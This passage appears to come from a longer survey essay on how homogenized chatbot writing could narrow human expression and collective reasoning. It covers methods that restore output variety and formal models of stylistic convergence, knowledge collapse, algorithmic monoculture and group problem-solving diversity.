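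Other methods teach a model to vary its answers on demand. *PRISM* (2026), unrelated to the collection of conversations with the same name, trains a model to produce different correct solutions through a control that developers can use during later training. In mathematics and programming, this kept answers varied during reinforcement learning and avoided the collapse that followed ordinary fine-tuning. Programs can check such answers, so developers can tell useful variety from mistakes more easily than they can with essays.

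These methods mainly target repetition within one model. *CreativityNeuro* (2026) adjusted the weights of trained models to encourage more unusual answers, and also measured similarity between models. Before the adjustment, "galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among the 30 most common words in all three model families in a single-word test of divergent thinking. The adjustment made different models' sentence-length answers 3.3% less alike and their paragraph-length answers 6.3% less alike. These gains are small, but they show that one method can reduce both repetition within a model and similarity between models.

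### Whether prompting can be enough

Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" (inference time is when a finished model is in use). Schaeffer and colleagues conclude that it is too early to call for expensive changes to training, because prompts already help. The two teams disagree partly because they measured different things, but more because they tried different remedies.

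Karouzos and colleagues tested only one change to a finished model, which was to make the Think versions of OLMo 3 answer without first writing out their reasoning. Accuracy dropped on mathematics and programming, and variety did not recover, except slightly in stories, where the average distance between answers rose by 0.046 after training had reduced it by 0.34. This rules out the reasoning format as the main cause of the lost variety. The team didn't try a poet prompt or a request for five answers, so the study doesn't show whether either would help.

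How much the prompts appear to help depends on the measure. The poet prompt nearly tripled effective rank, but it raised the average distance between embeddings, the measure Karouzos and colleagues used, by 30%. If OLMo's Think version, which kept 38% of its base model's variety, improved by the same proportion, it would reach about 49%, and most of the loss would remain. Verbalized sampling did better on Tulu, which kept 67% of its base model's variety with that prompt and 24% without it. The models and tasks differ, so the comparison is rough, but these figures suggest that prompts can recover a substantial part of the loss and probably not all of it.

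The claim that the problem "cannot be addressed at inference time alone" is therefore reasonable if it means that prompts don't fully restore variety, but too strong if it means that they don't help. Schaeffer and colleagues were right that Jiang's team had offered no evidence that changes to training would work, but the survey and programming experiments have since provided some. Training also has a practical advantage, because it changes the responses to plain requests, which are what most people type.

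### Keeping each user's own style

All these remedies are meant to make a model's answers differ from one another. Personalizing a model is instead meant to make each answer resemble the user's own writing. If this worked perfectly, assisted texts would vary in style as much as their users do.

The evidence so far is discouraging. In the experiments described earlier, a model's drafts for different people were alike by default, and models had difficulty imitating a particular writer even with samples. Neither experiment retrained a model on one person's writing, which might work better. The survey results offer some hope, since fine-tuning brought models closer to the people whose answers they learned from. But it took thousands of examples from many people, and few individuals have that many finished texts. Small amounts of data sometimes made a model less varied.

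Even a model that imitated every user's style perfectly could still supply them all with the same reasons.

### What the developers say they want

Some uniformity of style is intentional. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec as the company's formal framework for how models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes a default conversational style that is "warm, empathetic, and helpful", along with guidance on formatting and on how the style can be adapted. Training models toward one default tone presumably produces something close to it in most conversations, because most users never ask for another.

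OpenAI also commits to intellectual freedom, the idea that AI should let people explore, debate and create without arbitrary restrictions. This protects users who want to argue for something unusual, but it does less about uniformity, which is visible only across many users' texts. A model could allow every user this freedom and still suggest the same opening paragraph to all of them.

Anthropic's equivalent document, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), is different in kind and presents itself as the framework from which Claude's character and values emerge. Yet different documents need not lead to very different answers. In *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution*, a writer involved with OpenAI's Model Spec describes giving prompts to both ChatGPT and Claude for a lecture and finding their responses "more similar than different". One exception was that ChatGPT was willing to make fun of a short,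 balding computer science professor. This evidence is only anecdotal, but it fits the larger comparisons of rival companies' models.

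## Formal models of how uniform writing could affect a society's reasoning

If a chatbot suggests the same opening paragraph to a million people, each of them loses little. It is hard to test whether the public as a whole loses something, because the effects might take decades and there is no second society without chatbots to compare. Some researchers have therefore turned to formal models, which use a few equations to describe a simplified society. These models can't show that something is happening, but they can help researchers decide what to measure by showing what would have to be true for people to stay more alike and for this to do harm.

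### Two authors and a chatbot

*Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) describes an author's style as a set of proportions. Suppose writers differ only in how often they use "but" rather than "however". Author A uses "but" 80% of the time and author B uses it 20% of the time, so their styles are (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8). Both use a chatbot that writes each word half the time, so its style is (0.5, 0.5).

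At each step, an author moves part of the way toward a target:

target = (1 − λ) × preferred style + λ × chatbot's style

Here λ is conformity, which runs from 0 for someone who ignores the chatbot's style to 1 for someone who adopts it completely. With λ = 0.5, A's target for "but" is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.65. The authors therefore settle at (0.65, 0.35) and (0.35, 0.65). Adapting faster gets them to these values sooner but doesn't change the values.

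Thejaswi and colleagues measure the difference between two styles by their Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

H is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, and m is the average of the two styles. The divergence is the information, in bits, that a single "but" or "however" gives about which of the two authors wrote it. It is 0 if their styles are identical and 1 if they never use the same word. For the original styles, m is (0.5, 0.5), with an entropy of 1, and each author's entropy is 0.72, so the divergence is 0.28 bits. After the authors adapt, the divergence is 1 − 0.93, or 0.07 bits. The gap in their use of "but" has halved, from 60 percentage points to 30, while the divergence has fallen by three-quarters, so two researchers using different measures could describe the same change as a loss of half the variety or three-quarters of it.

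A chatbot's makers may also retrain it on what people write. Suppose the chatbot starts out writing "but" 30% of the time and "however" the rest. If it never changes, A and B settle at writing "but" 55% and 25% of the time. If its makers keep retraining it on equal amounts of text from A and B, it ends up at their average, 50%, and A and B settle at 65% and 35%.

| Chatbot | Its final share of "but" | Author A | Author B | Gap (points) | Divergence (bits) |
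|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 80% | 20% | 60 | 0.28 |
| Fixed | 30% | 55% | 25% | 30 | 0.07 |
| Retrained on both authors | 50% | 65% | 35% | 30 | 0.07 |
| Partly personalized | 65% for A, 35% for B | 72.5% | 27.5% | 45 | 0.15 |

Retraining moves the shared norm but leaves the gap at 30 points, because both authors keep pulling toward their own preferences. This result is exact only if everyone conforms to the same degree. When Thejaswi and colleagues gave 100 simulated authors different levels of conformity, retraining made them more alike than a fixed chatbot did.

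In the last row, each author has a personal chatbot that learns two-thirds from that author and one-third from the average of both authors. This restores half of the lost gap. A chatbot that learned only from its own user would restore all of it, but current chatbots are poor at imitating individual writers.

The most important assumption is that people's preferences never change. A always prefers to use "but" 80% of the time, even after years of using it 65% of the time, so someone who stopped using the chatbot would return to their old style. If an author's preference instead followed their current habit, nothing would pull them back, and everyone who conformed at all to a chatbot whose style stayed fixed would eventually write exactly like it. The experiment in which people reused a chatbot's words minutes later suggests that habits can shift a little. Whether preferences shift over years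 is unknown, and the formal model can't be used to find out.

### Why sensible people might conform too much

People presumably have reasons for adopting a chatbot's style, so Thejaswi and colleagues also let authors choose their conformity. An author gains b from writing close to the norm, for example because reviewers find the text clear. The author loses c by departing from their preferred style, and gains θ from being distinguishable from other authors. If everyone has the same b, c and θ, the levels of conformity are

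chosen by individuals = (b − θ) / (b − θ + c)

best for the group = (b − 2θ) / (b − 2θ + c)

or zero where the top of the fraction would be negative. The group's formula counts θ twice because distinctiveness involves two people. When one author moves toward the norm, everyone else also has one fewer distinctive colleague to contrast with, but the author has no reason to consider their loss. Even someone who refuses to conform becomes less distinctive in this sense as others do.

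Suppose b = 2 and c = θ = 1. Each author then chooses a conformity of 0.5, although the group would be best off if nobody conformed. If b = 3, each chooses 0.67 and the best level for the group is 0.5, so some standardization is worthwhile, but authors conform too much. If nobody values distinctiveness, so that θ = 0, the two formulas agree and convergence does no harm.

The proof requires that authors depart from the norm in unrelated ways. Thejaswi and colleagues extend it, under further conditions, to authors who depart in opposite ways, like A and B. The result can fail for authors who depart in the same way. For example, if two people both write "but" 80% of the time and one drops to 65%, they become easier to tell apart.

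Nobody has estimated b, c or θ for real writers. In Jo and Raghavan's experiment, people with a bonus for originality kept less of the chatbot's wording. The bonus in effect gave them a higher θ, and they conformed less, as the formula predicts. This suggests that people respond to incentives, but it doesn't show that they conform too much without a bonus.

The calculation of what is best for the group also leaves out readers. Thejaswi and colleagues point out that readers may enjoy variety, which would make the loss larger. But readers may also save time when everyone writes clearly in a familiar way, and if authors don't fully consider that benefit either, they might conform too little.

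### From style to reasoning

These equations describe word choice, and Thejaswi and colleagues explicitly exclude reasoning and intellectual perspective. Other researchers treat expression and thought together, although people who write alike can still disagree. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), for example, titled an article in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences* "The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought".

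For uniform style to narrow reasoning, the style has to carry something that reasoning needs. Expressions of confidence are the most plausible candidate. Suppose three experts advise on a yes-or-no question. One is right 90% of the time and the others 60%, and their mistakes are independent. If their wording reflects this, with a "certainly" from the first and a "perhaps" from the others, a reader can follow the first expert and be right 90% of the time. If a chatbot makes all three sound equally sure, the reader can do no better than follow the majority, which is right only 79% of the time:

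0.9 × (1 − 0.4²) + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.79

The group reasons worse because readers can no longer tell whom to trust, even though the arguments and the experts' views are unchanged. Part of this effect has appeared in an experiment, where the British participants' AI-assisted paragraphs varied less in how confident they seemed, mainly because the least confident writers gained most. This would make it harder to tell whom to trust only if people's own wording was a good guide to their accuracy. Many people are confidently wrong, and a chatbot that evened out their tone might remove a misleading signal.

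Sentence patterns might matter in a similar way. A writer who always follows a claim with three supporting points may stop looking for objections that don't fit the pattern. This is a reasonable conjecture, but experiments so far have mostly changed the substance of a chatbot's suggestions along with their style. For instance, people whose views shifted when they wrote with an opinionated assistant had read its arguments as well as its prose. To isolate style, researchers would have to give people the same arguments in uniform and varied wording, then compare the reasons they come up with afterwards.

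### Knowledge that drops out of circulation

A chatbot can also directly narrow what people know, whatever its style. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes an article about them without further help. The chatbot chose the films, but an AI detector would find nothing because the writer wrote the prose. The same narrowing happens when writers all rely on Google's top results, though AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

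In *AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse*, Peterson (2024) simulates how relying on AI could narrow public knowledge. He represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell curve, with familiar ideas in the middle and rare ones at the ends. In each round, 25 people decide whether to investigate the whole curve, pay less for an AI version that covers only the middle, or do nothing. Their 100 most recent findings make up public knowledge. People earn more when a finding brings public knowledge closer to the truth, so rare ideas become more valuable as fewer of them remain in public knowledge, and people who notice this will look for them.

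In Peterson's model, a technology that only makes some knowledge cheaper can leave the public knowing less. Peterson measures the distance between public knowledge and the truth on a scale from 0, for a perfect match, to 1. After nine generations, the distance is 0.09 when AI costs as much as ordinary research, 0.22 when AI is 20% cheaper, and 0.40 when it is 50% cheaper. The last figure is more than four times the first, although Peterson gives the ratio as 3.2.

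The size of the effect depends on how much the AI leaves out, an amount Peterson assumes. In the main simulation, the AI covers only ideas within 0.75 standard deviations of the center, which on an ordinary bell curve would exclude about 45% of ideas. When the AI covers ideas within two standard deviations, which would exclude about 5%, the effect is minimal. Wright and colleagues found a narrower range of claims in chatbot answers than in search results, but nobody has worked out where real chatbots fall on Peterson's scale.

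In Peterson's model, knowledge keeps shrinking only if each generation mistakes what it inherits for all there is. Otherwise, rare ideas become scarcer but the decline levels off. Peterson suggests that the "generations" could also be layers of AI, as when someone reads an AI summary of an article that was itself based on AI-edited pages. The damage is also smaller when people learn faster which sources are useful. The policy lesson may therefore be less about limiting AI than about making sure people can see what it omits.

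*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a different risk, that people who rely on AI may add less to general knowledge. A doctor who works through a difficult case helps the patient and also adds a little to what medicine knows. If an AI system solves the case, the patient still benefits, but the doctor may learn nothing to pass on. Each doctor still has good reason to use the AI, because the contribution to general knowledge mostly benefits other people.

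Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, simplify the argument to a balance between what a community forgets and what it adds:

share forgotten × stock of knowledge = new contributions

A community that forgets 10% of its knowledge each year and adds 5 units will have a steady stock of 50 units. If people make half as much effort and add only 2.5 units a year, the stock falls to 25. It may then fall further, because people with less general knowledge learn less from studying a particular case and so make even less effort. In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, this feedback can eventually destroy all general knowledge.

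That happens only if the AI is accurate enough and people cut their effort sharply in response. Kallel and El Louadi point out that nobody has measured how sharply people do this. The best-known evidence comes from Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers answer one another's questions. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, the number of questions there fell by about a quarter relative to comparable sites. But programmers may still be solving new problems and sharing the answers somewhere less visible. Kallel and El Louadi also object to the assumption that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues relax this assumption in an extension of their model, where AI can create some knowledge but can't fully replace human learning. The spiral is still possible in that version, but general knowledge no longer falls to zero.

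In this model, better sharing of what people learn always helps, but more accurate AI helps only up to a point. How people use AI also matters. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could learn for themselves, copy others or copy an AI system that tracked the population's average. Easy copying alone did not leave the population better off in the long run, because copied answers go out of date. Easy copying did help once people could switch to learning for themselves after a copied answer failed.

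### When everyone relies on the same tool

A tool that would improve any one decision on its own can make decisions worse overall. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove this in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* for two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool. Each firm ranks the candidates using either its own human evaluator or an algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available.

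Suppose there are three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0 to whichever firm hires them. Let each human evaluator put the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.8% of the time, with mistakes that follow a standard formula for imperfect rankings, the Mallows model. The average value of a firm's hire is then:

| This firm uses | Other firm uses a human | Other firm uses the algorithm |
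|---|---|---|
| A human | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The algorithm | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each firm gains by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. Both therefore use it and get 1.236, less than the 1.241 they would have had with human evaluators. They do worse because they share one ranking, and a second, independent ranking could have corrected its mistakes. If the algorithm wrongly puts the worst candidate in the top two, the firms are certain to hire that person, while two human evaluators are less likely to make the same mistake.

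The loss in this example is only about 0.5%, and it depends on the algorithm being just slightly better than people. If the algorithm put the best candidate first more than about 60.5% of the time, both firms would gain by sharing it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves a limit on the loss in a hiring market of this kind. As Thejaswi and colleagues summarize it, the best possible outcome is never more than twice as good as the one that self-interested firms reach. A twofold difference would be large, but it is a worst case, not an estimate. Robert Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk in such markets.

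Hiring differs from argument, but independent mistakes matter in any process in which people check one another. Suppose a reviewer notices a serious flaw in a paper 60% of the time. Two independent reviewers will catch it 1 − 0.4², or 84%, of the time. If both instead rely entirely on the same AI tool, which catches 70% of flaws, they will catch it only 70% of the time, even though each reviewer does better than before. They do best if only one of them uses the tool, which raises the rate to 88%. The modest overlap in conference reviews shows that real reviewers who use AI don't repeat each other completely, so the actual loss would be smaller.

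### Whether variety helps groups reason

A bolder claim is that varied groups are better at solving problems in general, not just at checking for flaws, even when their members are individually less able. The best-known mathematical version of this idea comes from Hong and Page (2004), whose paper *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* describes simulations in which a team chosen at random from a large pool of capable people did better than a team of the best individuals.

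Hankins, Muldoon and Schaefer (2023), in *Does (mis)communication mitigate the upshot of diversity?*, describe the usual setup. A team searches for the highest-valued of 2,000 possible solutions arranged in a ring. Each member has a fixed way of searching. Someone with the pattern (1, 11, 4) looks one place ahead, then eleven, then four, moving whenever a new place is better and stopping when none of the three is. A teammate with the same pattern adds nothing, because they get stuck in the same spot. A teammate who looks seven places ahead may be able to carry on from there.

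The best individuals tend to search in similar ways, so a team of them gets stuck more often than a more varied team. A chatbot that teaches everyone the same good method could have a similar effect. Each person would become better at searching on their own, but they would all get stuck at the same point.

Mathematicians and philosophers have criticized both the theorem and what people infer from it. In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, Thompson calls Hong and Page's arguments "fundamentally flawed" and says their paper misuses mathematics. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) extends the criticism to the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who used the theorem to defend democracy, and argues that the mathematics, properly applied, would support a form of rule by the most knowledgeable.

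The simulation results also depend on the kind of problem. In Hong and Page's version, neighboring solutions have unrelated values, so skill at one problem does little to predict skill at the next. Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, made the values change more smoothly, so that similar solutions tended to work about equally well. Teams of the best performers then did better than random teams, although random teams could do better again when there were more search methods to draw on. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models can't be used to predict reliably when it will.

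Hong and Page's simulations also assume that everyone agrees on which solutions are better, so the group adopts a better solution as soon as someone finds it. This assumption may be the most serious problem with applying their result to public argument, because people who argue about immigration or abortion often disagree about what would count as a good outcome. The result may apply quite well to a committee looking for the cheapest way to prevent floods, but much less to a debate over whose homes to protect first.

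A more dependable finding is that groups do better when they keep several options open for a while. The philosopher Kevin Zollman calls this transient diversity. In Zollman's simulations, scientists choose between competing methods, observe how well their choice works and share the results with colleagues. If every scientist immediately sees everyone else's results, a run of misleading early results can persuade the whole community to abandon the better method, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. Communities whose scientists have fewer contacts take longer to agree but more often settle on the better method.

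Zollman's historical example is stomach ulcers. A 1954 study convinced researchers that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and most stopped looking for a bacterial cause. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren overturned that view only in the 1980s. If the study had reached fewer people, someone might have found the bacteria sooner.

Other researchers have reached similar conclusions with quite different simulations. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* argues that stubborn individuals, noisy communication and sparse social networks can all help in the same way, by keeping a group from settling on a solution too soon. In *Better than Best*, groups whose members copied a random solution better than their own could outperform groups whose members always copied the best one they knew of. A chatbot that gives everyone the current best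 answer would encourage people to always copy the best solution.

The variety is useful only if it is temporary. A community that never agrees keeps spending money on methods that don't work, and in medicine it keeps giving patients the worse treatment. Zollman also found that very stubborn scientists with limited communication might never agree.

The effect of variety also depends on where it is in a network. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, simulated people with different knowledge and found that groups did best in the long run when neighbors knew similar things, because this kept distant parts of the network different from one another. It may therefore be harmless for chemists to write and think alike, provided that historians don't start to think like them. A chatbot that serves both fields is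 more worrying in this respect than a journal that imposes its style on one.

### The case for shared conventions

People can combine their ideas only if they understand one another, and a common way of writing helps them do so. Hankins and colleagues added misunderstandings to the Hong–Page simulations and made them more likely between people who differed more. Varied teams still tended to do better, by a margin that depended on the difficulty of the problem and how the team worked together. Ways of working together that limited the damage from misunderstandings in one setting increased it in another. Occasionally a misunderstanding helped, presumably because it led someone to a solution the team would not otherwise have tried.

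These results suggest that variety in style and variety in ideas can have opposite effects. An engineer and a nurse who know different things about hospital safety will learn more from each other if they use the same terms. A chatbot that standardized their wording without changing their observations could improve the group's reasoning. It might also help people whose unusual style leads readers to dismiss them. But chatbots sometimes change the observations too, as the experiments with polishing and autocomplete showed.

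Rare arguments may also be rare because they are bad. Peterson's curve represents the truth, so everything at its ends is worth knowing, but in real debates many unusual claims are wrong. Suppose that 90 of 100 common arguments are sound, but only 20 of 100 rare ones are. Dropping all the rare arguments raises the share of sound ones from 55% to 90%, which makes a reader who picks arguments at random much better off, but it also loses 20 sound arguments that may not appear anywhere else.

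Which of these matters more depends on what happens to the arguments next. If people mostly believe what they read, the average quality matters, and a chatbot that repeats the common arguments helps them. If a committee, a court or a scientific field tests each argument and keeps the good ones, it can discard the 80 bad ones with some extra time, so it matters more that someone proposes the good ones in the first place.
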